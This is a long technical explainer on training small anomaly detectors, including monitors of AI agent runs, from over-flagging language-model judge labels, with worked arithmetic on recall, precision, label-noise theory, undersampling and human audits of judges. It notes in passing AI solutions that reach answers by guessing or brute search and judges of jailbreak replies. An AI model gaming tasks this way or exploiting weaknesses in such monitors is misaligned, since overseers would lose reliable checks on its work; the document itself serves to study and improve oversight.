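# Training anomaly detectors on machine-made labels that flag too much: effects on recall and precision

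## Silver labels, judges and detectors

An anomaly detector is a program that reads cases one at a time, such as payments, log files or the recorded work of an AI agent, and flags the ones that look wrong. To train one, developers need thousands of examples labeled normal or anomalous, and they increasingly use a large language model to label them. The model or program that assigns the labels is the *judge*, and a label from the judge that developers treat as true is a *silver label*. A *gold label* is one that human annotators have settled. It serves as the reference, though people also disagree about hard cases. The *detector* is a second model, usually far smaller, that learns from the silver labels to flag anomalies by itself. *Distillation* here means supervised training of a detector to reproduce a judge's verdicts.

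Some judges flag uncertain cases, so a training set can contain many harmless cases labeled "anomalous". A detector trained on that set might repeat the false alarms, which people would then have to read, or it might drop them and still flag the real anomalies.

### Why train a second model

A judge good enough to write the labels could also do the detecting, but the usual objection is its cost. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal sorts about 148,000 records of AI coding sessions to decide which ones should train an in-house model. A judge built on a frontier model, one of the strongest available, cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions and took 1.77 seconds per session. One pass through the whole pool would have cost roughly $1,000 and taken 73 hours. The 4-billion-parameter model trained to replace it processes 1,000 sessions in about three minutes on one graphics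 processor, for about six cents. Most of the saving comes from how the two models answer. The judge writes out its reasoning and runs the whole network once for every word fragment it produces, whereas the small model reads the session once and returns a probability for each permitted answer.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Jev, a commercial decision model. Jev took 0.15 seconds per judgment and cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 1.89 seconds and cost $12.182. Jev was 1.7 percentage points less accurate on the pooled public tests. A one-time cost of a thousand dollars is small, but it adds up when the categories change and someone has to run everything again.

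PayPal had other reasons too. The transcripts contained source code and internal host names, and could not leave the company. The old labels were also out of date. Weng and colleagues ran two new frontier judges over 500 sessions. The judges agreed on 376, but their shared verdict matched the stored label in only 101 of those. A company that owns its detector can at least keep the version unchanged, although this also preserves any errors the detector has learned.

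The alternative to silver labels is to pay human annotators, which is expensive for long cases. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of labelling a trace, the step-by-step record of an AI system at work, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. For the TRAIL dataset, five people spent a total of about 115 minutes on each trace, or $38. The experts behind another dataset, Who&When, needed 84.3 person-hours for 184 traces, or about $9.20 each. A language-model judge labelled a third dataset, MAST, at an average of $1.80 per trace. At these rates, labelling 10,000 traces would cost between $92,000 and $380,000 with human annotators and $18,000 with the judge.

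A model can also draft labels for people to review. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes manual annotation alone as "prohibitively expensive" for its 1,794 agent runs with more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people decided every final label. These count as gold labels, although annotators who start from the same draft may agree partly because of the draft. This method still requires someone to read each run in full.

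### From judge to detector

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) illustrates the whole process on a task unrelated to anomaly detection. The task was to decide whether a word like "Solar" or "Gemini" in a scientific article refers to the language model of that name. A researcher coded 150 passages by hand. Dunivin then turned the coding rules into a prompt for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked the model's answers against the hand coding, and had it label 1,500 more passages. Dunivin used these silver labels to train SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, which could then classify candidate mentions from 21 million articles.

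Pipelines for anomalies follow the same course with a few complications. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 31,264 agent runs and uses a judge that works in stages. The first stage passes on any run with suspicious evidence. A later stage either matches the run to an anomaly type from a fixed list and cites the steps that support the match, or sends the run to review. Further stages locate where the problem began and check that the answers are consistent.

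Liu and colleagues filter the labels, training only on those the judge gave with high confidence. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it disproportionately removes difficult cases too. Weng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their evaluation. They included a session only if the judge's labels confirmed its category, so ambiguous sessions are probably under-represented and the accuracy figures may overstate the detector's performance on borderline traffic. Filtering also fails to remove labels that the judge got wrong with high confidence.

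Training adjusts the detector's parameters whenever its predicted label for a case differs from the silver label. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to reply with a single token, either "normal" or one of five anomaly types. They discarded normal runs until about two remained for every anomaly. Developers often do this when anomalies are rare, since otherwise a detector can do well by calling everything normal. But the detector then trains on a far higher proportion of anomalies than it will meet in use, which by itself makes it more likely to flag a case.

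Most detectors compute a score for each case, often a probability, and flag the case if its score is above a *threshold*. Developers can adjust the threshold to counter over-flagging. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. Even a detector that answers in one word has a threshold of a sort, because it picks the word with the highest probability.

The last step is a human audit. People label a sample of cases, preferably without seeing the silver labels, and developers compare the results. Which sets of labels they compare matters a great deal. Dunivin reports that the judge agreed with the human coder on 95.3% of passages and, separately, that SciBERT agreed with the judge on 92.1%. Neither figure measures how often SciBERT agreed with the human coder. If both rates held on the same passages, SciBERT's error rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if its disagreements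 with the judge mostly corrected the judge's errors, to about 13%, if they were all new errors.

Finding out requires testing the detector itself on gold labels, as *Auto-Features* (2026) did for a model that recognises equipment features in car adverts. The detector was trained only on a language model's labels for 814 adverts. On 210 adverts that people had annotated, it scored 55.2% on F1, a kind of average of recall and precision (both defined below). The language model's own labels scored 70.2% against the same human reference. This comparison slightly favours the language model, which received the human-corrected mentions and only had to link them to the right feature. In an audit of cases where the detector and the annotators disagreed, about a third traced back to omissions or wrong links in the gold labels.

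PayPal's small model scored 91% on one of its yes-or-no questions, but an answer counted as correct if it matched the verdict of one frontier model used as a judge. The judge changed its verdict on 8.5% of the sessions it judged twice.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an operator has 1,000 recorded runs of an AI agent. Human annotators would call 80 of them anomalous, perhaps because the agent saw an error message and carried on regardless, and the other 920 normal. The *prevalence*, the share of real anomalies among all cases, is 8%. A judge labels all 1,000 runs and flags all 80 anomalies, but it also flags 7% of the normal runs, about 64.

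| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say anomalous | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| People say normal | 64 | 856 | 920 |
| Total | 144 | 856 | 1,000 |

The 64 cases are *over-flags*, which the judge labels anomalous and people label normal. *Recall*, the share of real anomalies that the judge flags, is 80 out of 80, or 100%. *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real anomalies, is 80 out of 144, or 56%. So 44% of the judge's flags are wrong, even though its recall is perfect and its false-alarm rate sounds modest.

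The reason is that normal runs outnumber anomalies by more than eleven to one, and 7% of a large group can rival the whole of a small one. Write p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate on normal cases. Then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

At 8% prevalence and full recall, half of all flags are wrong once the false-positive rate f reaches 8.7%. The same judge would have a precision of 93% on a test set that was half anomalies, but 13% on a stream where one run in a hundred is anomalous. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence, and a test set enriched with anomalies will overstate the precision of any over-flagging judge in use.

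Plain agreement also hides the problem. This judge agrees with people on 936 of the 1,000 runs, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 920.

A real judge also has some *misses*, cases it labels normal but people label anomalous. If it had missed four of the 80 anomalies, recall would fall to 95% and precision would barely change, at 76 out of 140. With 64 over-flags and four misses, the judge's labels would be *conservative labels*, meaning silver labels whose errors are mostly over-flags because the judge flags uncertain cases.

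The effect on the detector also depends on which 64 runs the judge gets wrong. Under *uniform label error*, every normal run has the same 7% chance of a false flag. Under *systematic label error*, the mistakes are concentrated in recognisable kinds of run. For example, the judge might flag every run in which the agent admits that it could not check its answer, even when it was right to admit this. The table is the same in both cases, but only systematic error gives the detector a pattern of mistakes to learn.

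### Two meanings of "conservative"

The word "conservative" causes real confusion, because researchers use it for opposite errors. *Jev-Guard* (2026) uses it in the sense of the definition above. The paper compares two guards that approve or block an agent's actions, and calls one "more conservative" for declining 25 proposed actions during normal tasks where the other declined three. (It also declines to call those 25 false alarms, since nobody had produced gold labels for individual actions, and a normal task can still contain a bad step.)

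In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use "conservative" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean cautious about the size of a claim, even if cases are missed. They built a panel of language models to spot solutions that reach a correct answer by guessing or brute search. Measured against expert labels, the panel wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%) and missed 40 of 103 confirmed shortcuts (39%). Because the panel found fewer shortcuts than the experts did, the paper presents its rates as "conservative lower bounds".

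Whether the panel's count is a lower bound also depends on prevalence. At those two error rates, the panel under-counts only where shortcuts make up more than about 30% of solutions. Below that, its false alarms would outnumber its misses and the count would be too high. The rates evidently vary, since the panel flagged just 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so the bound may well hold in practice. But the same labeling method can under-count in one setting and over-count in another, and readers cannot tell from the word "conservative" alone which error to expect. Liu and colleagues use it both for a judge that flags too readily and for a rule that gives no location rather than a badly supported one.

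### The claim about over-flagging labels

In the first version of the OpenClawBench paper, from May 2026, Liu and colleagues compared silver labels with human verdicts on 300 runs. They found ten over-flags and two misses, a ratio they called "favorable for supervised distillation". They argue that a judge that leans towards flagging misses few real anomalies, so the detector trains on nearly all of them with the correct label and keeps its recall. In their account, the extra flags reduce precision somewhat during training, but the detector "learns to discount" them.

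The idea is attractive because it would make over-flagging the less harmful kind of mistake. But it is an interpretation, since the audit behind it compares the judge with people and does not involve the detector. Elsewhere in the same version, Liu and colleagues warn that silver labels carry the calibration profile of the model that produced them and that detectors trained on them "inherit that profile". A detector that fully inherited the judge's tendency to over-flag would not be discounting the judge's excess flags.

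The claim contains two predictions, and either could hold without the other. The first, about recall, is that a detector trained on the 1,000 runs above and given another 1,000 of the same kind should catch close to all of the 80 new anomalies, as people define them. The second, about discounting, is that the detector should flag clearly fewer of the 920 new normal runs than the 64 the judge would have flagged. Both need checking on the same runs at the same threshold, because raising the threshold can cut false alarms while lowering recall.

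They also need gold labels, because a detector scores worse on a silver test set when it correctly ignores the judge's false flags. A detector that worked exactly as claimed would flag all 80 real anomalies and none of the 64 harmless runs. Scored against the judge's 144 flags, it would appear to have missed 64 anomalies, and its measured recall would be 56% instead of 100%.

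## What theory predicts when labels flag too much

Research on classifiers trained with wrong labels began decades before language-model judges existed, and it applies to both the recall prediction and the discounting prediction. The effect depends on which cases the judge wrongly flags. If it flags harmless cases at random, a well-trained detector reproduces almost none of these mistakes. If it keeps wrongly flagging one recognisable kind of case, the detector learns to flag that kind too, sometimes more consistently than the judge did.

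### From true probability to silver probability

Let x be all the information in a case that is available to the detector, and let p(x) be the probability that human annotators would call a case with that information anomalous. (The p in the precision formula above is the prevalence, which is the average of p(x) over all cases.) Many cases have a p(x) close to 0 or 1. Others fall in between, because people disagree about them or because the record lacks the information needed to settle the question.

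Let a be the over-flag rate, the chance that the judge flags a normal case, and b the miss rate, the chance that it passes an anomaly. The judge can arrive at a flag in two ways. Either the case is anomalous and the judge catches it, which has probability (1 − b)p(x), or the case is normal and the judge over-flags it, which has probability a(1 − p(x)). The sum is the *silver probability*, the chance that a case with content x carries the silver label "anomalous":

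q(x) = (1 − b)p(x) + a(1 − p(x)) = (1 − a − b)p(x) + a

A detector trained on silver labels estimates q, because the labels contain no separate information about p. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues call this setting class-conditional noise, which is another name for uniform label error.

The graph of q against p is a straight line from a to 1 − b. The line rises as long as a + b is below 1. When a + b equals 1, the line is flat. The judge then flags normal cases and anomalies equally often, so its labels are worthless. For the judge of the thousand runs, a = 0.07 and b = 0, so a + b is far below 1.

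### Uniform errors move only the threshold

Because q rises with p, a detector that has learned q ranks cases in the same order as one that has learned p from gold labels. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for a wider family of label errors. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) reaches an equivalent result for the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The best detector for the flawed labels has the same curve as the best detector for the true ones, so every trade-off between misses and false alarms is still available, but a given threshold now produces a different trade-off.

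To find where it lands, set q to 0.5 and solve for p:

p = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the revised OpenClawBench paper, Liu and colleagues report an audit of 300 runs. People called 25 of them anomalous and 275 normal, and the silver labels matched the human verdict on 280. If all 20 disagreements were normal runs labelled anomalous, then a is 20/275, or 7.3%, b is zero, and a cut at 0.5 on q is a cut at 0.46 on p. That assumption is probably close to the truth, because 14.8% of the whole test set has an anomalous silver label, whereas people called only 8.3% of the audited runs anomalous.

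The extra flags in the labels do little damage. The detector flags cases with p between 0.46 and 0.5, which a detector trained on gold labels would pass. A normal run with p = 0.02 scores 0.09, which is too high but still far below 0.5. Recall does not fall, because lowering the cut only adds flags. Both predictions hold, so this is the best case for the claim that a detector learns to discount extra flags. If the features separated anomalies cleanly from normal runs, a detector trained this way would flag the 80 real anomalies in the thousand-run example and none of the 64 normal runs that the judge wrongly flagged.

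This works even though so many of the flags are wrong, because the detector also learns from the runs that were not flagged. For every 100 harmless runs of a given kind, the training set holds about 7 labeled "anomalous" and 93 labeled "normal", so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

The vote still works when the judge over-flags moderately, but it fails badly as the over-flag rate approaches 50%. If the judge misses no anomalies, an over-flag rate of 20% puts the cut at p = 0.38, a rate of 40% puts it at 0.17, and at 50% the detector flags everything. Rates in the upper part of that range occur in practice. In the revised paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without training on the task, flagged 42% of the test runs. Measured against the silver labels, it flagged about 35% of the normal runs and missed 19% of the anomalies. A judge with those error rates would put the cut at about 0.33 if its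 errors were uniform.

If a and b are known, cutting q at (1 + a − b)/2, which is 0.54 in the audit example, restores the cut at 0.5 on p. Natarajan and colleagues show that penalising mistakes on the two kinds of label unequally during training can have the same effect. If some cases are certainly normal, the lowest scores in a large pool approximate a, the over-flag rate, because q never falls below a. But this estimate relies on the extreme end of a fitted model's output, and a modest number of gold labels measures the rate more directly.

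Misses have the opposite effect and lower the scores. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied databases that list some of the proteins with a given property and don't label any others. Treating the unlisted proteins as negatives produces labels with misses but no over-flags. If each true member has the same chance, 1 − b, of being listed, then q = (1 − b)p. The ranking is again unchanged, but no score can exceed 1 − b. In their synthetic example, only 20% of the positive points were labeled, so q could not exceed 0.2 and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged nothing. The right threshold was 0.1. Elkan and Noto estimated the 0.2 limit as 0.193 from a validation set with only 20 labeled examples.

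At the audit's error rates, over-flags and misses both have a small effect. A uniform miss rate of 7.3% with no over-flags would raise the cut to 0.54, about as far as the over-flags lowered it.

All of this assumes that the detector has learned q accurately, which a simple model may not do. In 2008, the computer scientists Philip Long and Rocco Servedio constructed cases where a linear classifier trained with one of the usual loss functions performs close to random guessing, even under uniform label noise. A fine-tuned language model is far more flexible than a linear classifier, but that flexibility also lets it learn patterns in the judge's mistakes.

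### When the judge keeps making the same mistake

A language-model judge's errors probably depend on the case. It may misread one tool's output every time, or treat every apology as a sign of trouble. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) covers this by letting both error rates vary with the case. The formula for q stays the same, except that a(x) and b(x) replace a and b.

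Leave misses aside again. The silver probability is then above 0.5 whenever

a(x) > (0.5 − p(x)) / (1 − p(x))

For a kind of case that people would call anomalous only 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.47. Once the judge flags more than about 47% of the normal cases of that kind, most cases of that kind are labeled "anomalous", which did not happen under uniform error. The detector's best guess for the whole kind is then "anomalous", so it learns the over-flags as a rule.

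The table below shows how much this matters for the thousand runs. In every row, the judge makes 64 over-flags and has a precision of 56%. The rows differ only in where the over-flags fall. The detector is an idealised one that recognises each kind of run, finds all 80 anomalies and flags at a threshold of 0.5.

| Where the 64 over-flags fall | Share of those runs the judge flags | Normal runs the detector flags | Detector's precision |
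|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 920 normal runs | 7% | 0 | 100% |
| On one kind of run, with 160 examples | 40% | 0 | 100% |
| On one kind of run, with 80 examples | 80% | 80 | 50% |

In the last row, the detector does worse than its judge. The judge passed 16 of the 80 harmless runs, but the detector flags all 80. Because the detector uses a fixed cutoff, it always flags the kinds of runs that the judge usually flags. For the same reason, it never flags the kinds that the judge flags only sometimes, so it flags no harmless runs in the second row. Either outcome can occur with an overall over-flag rate of 7%, so an audit that reports only the overall rate isn't enough to predict what the detector will do.

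More silver labels do not help in the last row, because they would only make the detector's estimate of q = 0.8 more precise. A better training method cannot find the mistake from the labels alone either, because the labels would look the same if runs of that kind really were anomalous 80% of the time. Im and Grigas (2023) prove a general version of this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, showing that a learner cannot be sure of recovering the true classifier without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

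*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) defines a *relative signal strength* at each x, which for two classes is (q(x) − 0.5)/(p(x) − 0.5), or zero if that ratio is negative. A harmless kind of run with p = 0.05 has a strength of 0.85 under the uniform 7.3% over-flag rate. If the judge over-flags 60% of that kind, q rises to 0.62, which is above 0.5 while p is below it, so the strength is zero. Where the strength is well above zero, a detector trained as though the labels were clean approaches the right answer as data accumulates. Where a share ε of all cases has no usable signal, any training method has a worst case in which its error rate is at least ε/2 higher than the ideal classifier's. For the 80 runs in the last row, ε/2 is 4% of all cases. Zhu and colleagues also show that ignoring the noise comes within a small factor of this limit, so noise-correcting methods have little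 room to improve on plain training in the worst case.

Menon and colleagues prove in the 2016 paper that the cut at 0.5 stays correct under errors that vary from case to case, as long as the judge is equally likely to over-flag and to miss at any given x and errs less than half the time. A judge that leans towards flagging has unequal error rates, so this proof does not cover it. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the exact condition, which is that the most probable label for each x must be the same before and after the noise. The judge meets that condition only where its over-flags stay in the minority. Even for balanced noise, the guarantee holds only at 0.5. An operator who wants to flag everything with p above 0.2 would need to cut q at 0.23 where the error rate is 5% and at 0.38 where it is 30%, and so would have to know the error rate for each kind of case.

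Systematic error can also change the ranking of runs. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 75% of the harmless runs in which an agent admits that it could not check its answer. With p = 0.05, those runs have a q of 0.76. Suppose also that people would call a second group of runs anomalous 60% of the time, and that the judge wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless runs in that group. Their q is 0.61. The detector then scores the mostly harmless first group above the mostly anomalous second group, so no single threshold can flag the second group without also flagging the first.

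But systematic over-flagging does not always do this. With no misses, the formula for q becomes

1 − q(x) = (1 − a(x))(1 − p(x))

If the judge over-flags more often the more anomalous a case looks to people, the ranking survives, because the chance that a case is normal and the chance that the judge leaves a normal case unflagged both fall as p rises. This matches the definition of conservative labels, in which over-flagging comes from genuine doubt. Suppose such a judge over-flags 2% of normal cases where p is 0.05 and 40% where p is 0.3. The silver probabilities are then 0.07 and 0.58. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 will flag the second group, which is too cautious if the aim is to cut at p = 0.5, but a higher threshold corrects this. In the 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues prove a broader version of this result that also allows for misses, under some conditions on how the two error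 rates vary.

If the judge over-flags because it is unsure about borderline cases, the developer can compensate by adjusting the detector's threshold. But if the judge misunderstands harmless cases, the detector may score some of them above real anomalies, and changing the threshold won't correct that order.

### Perfect imitation reproduces the judge's errors

Distillation trains a detector to agree with the judge. Precision and recall depend only on which cases a model flags, so a detector that flags exactly the same cases as the judge has the same precision and recall. On the 300 audited runs, still counting all 20 disagreements as over-flags, such a detector would flag 45 runs, 25 of them correctly, giving it 100% recall and 56% precision.

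A detector that reproduced the silver labels exactly would have an F1 of 100% against them and 71% against people's labels. A detector that dropped every over-flag would score 71% against the silver labels and 100% against people's. A developer who picks the version with the best silver score will therefore pick the better imitator, even if another version agrees more often with people. The revised OpenClawBench paper acknowledges that its silver test set helped to guide the choice of training schedule and checkpoint (the saved version of the model). Liu and colleagues give this as a reason why their detector's score on that test set may be optimistic. Choosing a checkpoint this way also favors versions that reproduce the judge's mistakes.

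A detector that only imitates the judge can be no more precise than the judge. To be more precise, it has to differ from the judge on cases the judge labels wrongly. The arithmetic above shows that this happens where over-flags are a minority among cases the detector cannot tell apart.

That last condition makes uniformity depend partly on the detector. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, its errors are not random, and a detector with unlimited data and capacity could learn all of them. They act like random noise only when the detector cannot learn the pattern behind them. A small model trained on a few thousand examples may therefore average away mistakes that a larger model with more data would reproduce. A bigger detector is usually meant to match its labels more closely, but here that could lower precision.

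Real judges' verdicts do vary somewhat at random. PayPal's judge, for example, gave inconsistent verdicts on some sessions. A detector can average out this randomness, but not an error that the judge repeats every time.

### Why rarity makes the two errors so unequal

When anomalies are rare, over-flags and misses at the same rate produce very different training sets. In the audited sample, flagging 7.3% of the 275 normal runs adds 20 wrong "anomalous" labels to the 25 right ones, so 44% of those labels are wrong. Missing 7.3% of the 25 anomalies would mislabel fewer than two runs as normal, making 0.7% of the "normal" labels wrong.

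At a prevalence of 1%, the same over-flag rate would make 88% of the "anomalous" labels wrong. In theory, a detector can still learn from such a set. Blanchard and colleagues also measure label error as the share of each labeled class that is wrong, and they set two conditions for learning. First, the two shares must add up to less than one, so one class can be mostly wrong if the other is clean enough. Second, neither true class may be a mixture of the other class and something else. Normal runs would break this condition if, for example, a portion of them looked just like the anomalies as a whole. Under uniform error, the cut also stays at p = 0.46, because its formula does not include prevalence.

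A detector needs more examples to learn the same pattern when the labels flag too much. It learns what anomalies have in common by comparing the two labeled classes, and the classes differ less when 20 of the 45 runs labeled anomalous are ordinary. With few examples, the detector may instead learn features that the wrongly flagged runs happen to share.

A single miss does more harm than a single over-flag. An over-flag removes one of 275 normal examples, which will hardly affect the detector. A miss removes one of 25 anomalies, or 4% of them, and puts it among the normal runs as a counterexample. A bound in Menon and colleagues' 2015 paper allows a rough comparison. It limits how far a detector's error in learning the silver labels can carry over into *balanced error*, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on the true labels. For uniform error and a fixed prevalence, the multiplier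 in the bound is proportional to 1/(1 − a − b), in which a and b count equally. The 20 over-flags and the two misses therefore have about the same effect on the multiplier, and one miss weighs about as much as eleven over-flags because normal examples outnumber anomalies eleven to one. This is only part of the harm, since 20 wrong labels also make q harder to learn. Balanced error also treats the two classes as equally important, which an operator may not.

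The detector can also learn the judge's misses. If the judge passes more than half of the clear anomalies of one kind, the detector learns to pass every anomaly of that kind. Suppose that 5 of the 80 anomalies in the thousand-run example are of a type that the judge recognizes poorly, and it passes 4 of them. The overall miss rate is only 5%, but the detector will pass every future anomaly of that type. Small types are common in practice. Three of the five anomaly types in the OpenClawBench test set have fewer than 35 examples each, among 2,646 runs.

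This gives some support to the argument for conservative labels. If a judge flags uncertain cases, the majority label for rare anomalies stays correct. If its extra flags are scattered, the many correctly labeled normal runs cancel them, but only if those runs are in the training set.

### Discarding normal examples changes the vote

That protection weakens when developers discard normal runs before training. Liu and colleagues kept roughly one in three. At that rate, the 93 correctly labeled harmless runs that outweighed 7 over-flagged ones drop to 31, and the share of harmless runs with wrong labels rises from 7% to 19%.

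Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, set out the algebra. If a developer keeps every case labeled "anomalous" and a random fraction k of those labeled "normal", the odds of the "anomalous" label at each x go up by a factor of 1/k. A detector that reports a score s after such training corresponds to a silver probability of

q = ks / (1 − s + ks)

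With k = 1/3 and s = 0.5, q is 0.25. The earlier formula, with a = 7.3% and b = 0, then gives a cut on p of about 0.19. The over-flags alone lowered the cut from 0.5 to 0.46, and discarding two-thirds of the normal runs lowers it further to 0.19. Most of the drop therefore comes from a routine step in preparing the data, and little of it from the judge.

Liu and colleagues' detector flags 18.2% of test runs, which is higher than the 14.8% rate in its silver labels. The formula predicts a difference in this direction, although imperfect learning could also produce it.

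Discarding runs labelled normal also means that less over-flagging is enough to teach the detector a systematic mistake. For a kind of case with p = 0.05, the detector learns the mistake once the judge over-flags 47% of the normal cases. If only one in three of the runs labelled normal is kept, that threshold drops to 21%. In the second row of the table, the judge over-flags 40% of 160 harmless runs. The detector flags none of the 160 when all the runs labelled normal are kept, but it flags all of them when only a third are kept, and its precision falls from 100% to 33%.

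Some developers go further and balance the two labels exactly. In the audited sample this means keeping 45 of the 255 runs with a "normal" label, which puts the cut on q at 0.15, the silver prevalence, and the cut on p at 0.083, the true prevalence. Menon and colleagues explain this match in the 2015 paper. They show that the best detector for balanced error flags every case with above-average risk, and that under uniform error the same cases are above average by either set of labels. A developer can therefore minimise balanced error without knowing a or b. Menon and colleagues find that essentially no other measure has this property for arbitrary error rates. But balanced error is a poor guide when anomalies are rare. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a balanced error of 10%, yet at a prevalence of 8.3% more than half of its flags are wrong.

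In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out how changing the mix of training examples shifts a classifier's threshold. For the methods studied there, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, Elkan recommended leaving the mix alone, estimating probabilities from the data as given and setting the threshold afterwards. Discarding examples saves computing time, which matters more for a language model with 12 billion parameters than for a decision tree, but the resulting scores then need correcting. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that, in ensembles of decision trees, rebalancing the training data left F1 flat or slightly higher but distorted the predicted probabilities, most of all where one class was very rare. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss the distortion. One round of recalibration on held-out data roughly restored the probabilities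 without changing the ranking.

In the audited example, the formulas give a threshold of about 0.78 for flagging cases with p above 0.5 when the detector is trained on one normal label in three. At that threshold, the detector again does not flag the 160 runs that the judge over-flagged 40% of the time, which score 0.67. It still flags the 80 runs that the judge over-flagged 80% of the time, which score 0.92. A threshold high enough to exclude those 80 runs would also exclude every real anomaly with a silver probability below 0.8.

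## Audits of judges against human labels

Whether a detector can avoid repeating its judge's false flags depends on how often the judge flags normal cases, how often it misses anomalies, and which cases it gets wrong. Detailed human audits exist for judges of text written by language models, such as answers to quiz questions, replies to harmful requests and solutions to science problems. In these audits, the equivalent of an anomaly is a false answer, a harmful reply or an invalid solution.

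If an audit reports only a judge's precision and recall, readers can calculate the over-flag rate (the share of good cases that the judge flags) from those two figures and the numbers of good and bad cases in the sample.

### Judges that flag too much

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, use GPT-5 mini to label answers for training detectors of *hallucinations*, which are false or invented statements by a language model. They checked this judge on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, using answers that people had marked correct or incorrect. The judge flagged 83 of the 980 correct answers (8.5%) and missed 4 of the 873 incorrect ones (0.46%). That is about 21 over-flags for every miss, which is very close to the ideal of conservative labels. The over-flagged answers were typically right but hedged or incompletely phrased.

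The over-flag rate of the judge's first verdicts was probably higher than 8.5%. Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 answers. Whenever the judge flagged one, they asked it to check again from its own knowledge, and they discarded the 147 answers that it then cleared. If people had marked all 147 correct, the over-flag rate before this step would have been 20%, so the true rate is between 8.5% and 20%.

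The same second check discarded about 3% of answers on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA but 18% to 25% on SQuAD. SQuAD's questions were written about particular passages, which the answering models did not see, so a reasonable answer can easily differ from the reference. The judge, prompt and procedure were the same on both benchmarks, so the discard rate evidently depends heavily on the kind of question.

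About 47% of the audited answers were incorrect, and 91% of the judge's flags were right. If only 8% had been incorrect, as in the thousand-run example, about half of the flags would have been right.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, audited a different judge, GLM-5.1, on answers to questions about recent news. One person labeled 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Compared with these labels, the judge made 20 over-flags and 7 misses. The OpenClawBench audit also found more over-flags than misses, though its counts were much smaller.

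Dividing those errors by the human totals gives an over-flag rate of 18% (20 of 113) and a miss rate of 8% (7 of 87). These rates don't apply to the full training set, because the sample contained 100 answers that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed, while the judge flagged 66% of the full set's 9,272 answers. If a fifth of those flags and 7% of the passes were wrong, as in the sample, the over-flag rate would be about 30% and the miss rate about 4%. A sample balanced on the judge's verdicts can therefore understate the over-flag rate of a judge that flags too much. These estimates are rough because the sample was also balanced on the verdict of a simpler labeling method.

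The judge may over-flag partly because its prompt puts two different faults, "unsupported or hallucinated content", under one label. In one example from Fonseca and colleagues, the question is who was named Director of the Year at a film festival. The evidence identifies the winner only as the director of "Barbie". One model correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but the judge labeled the answer hallucinated.

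### Judges that miss bad cases

Other judges, such as the shortcut panel of Ren and colleagues, err in the opposite direction. The panel has a 39% miss rate and a 17% over-flag rate. Each solution's gold label came from one expert with a doctorate in mathematics, physics or chemistry, who later reviewed it. The audit therefore cannot measure how often experts would have disagreed with each other.

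The overall rates conceal large differences between subjects. These counts follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Subject | Over-flags | Misses | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 of 53 clean | 11 of 45 shortcuts | 79% |
| Physics | 7 of 72 clean | 11 of 26 shortcuts | 68% |
| Chemistry | 16 of 65 clean | 18 of 32 shortcuts | 47% |

In chemistry, more than half of the panel's flags were wrong, and the panel also missed more than half of the shortcuts. The two kinds of error almost cancelled out, so the panel flagged 31% of the solutions, close to the experts' 33%. A developer who compared only these totals would have thought the labels were good.

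Part of the reason may be the form shortcuts take in chemistry. In most of the shortcuts the panel found, the model guessed the answer by recalling a likely compound and checking that it fit the data. This can look much like a proper identification, and telling the two apart requires knowing which other compounds would also fit.

The panel's design also made it less likely to flag a solution. Flagging required votes from two of the three models, and a model could not vote on a solution it had written, so in those cases both of the others had to agree. Ren and colleagues excluded these votes to keep comparisons between models fair, although allowing them would have raised agreement with the experts from 75.4% to 77.7%. They also revised the prompt to excuse legitimate uses of enumeration and standard theorems. GPT-5.2, one of the panel members, tended to over-flag under the final prompt, so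 they kept it on the previous version.

Small general-purpose models can miss far more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request. The test set had 596 replies, each labeled by three people, with the majority verdict as the gold label. Gao compared a classifier trained for this task with three small chat models that received a short written instruction. The counts here follow from the published precision and recall:

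| Judge | Over-flags, of 326 harmless replies | Misses, of 270 harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (trained for the task) | 52 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41 (13%) | 95 (35%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 (1%) | 223 (83%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2 (1%) | 254 (94%) |

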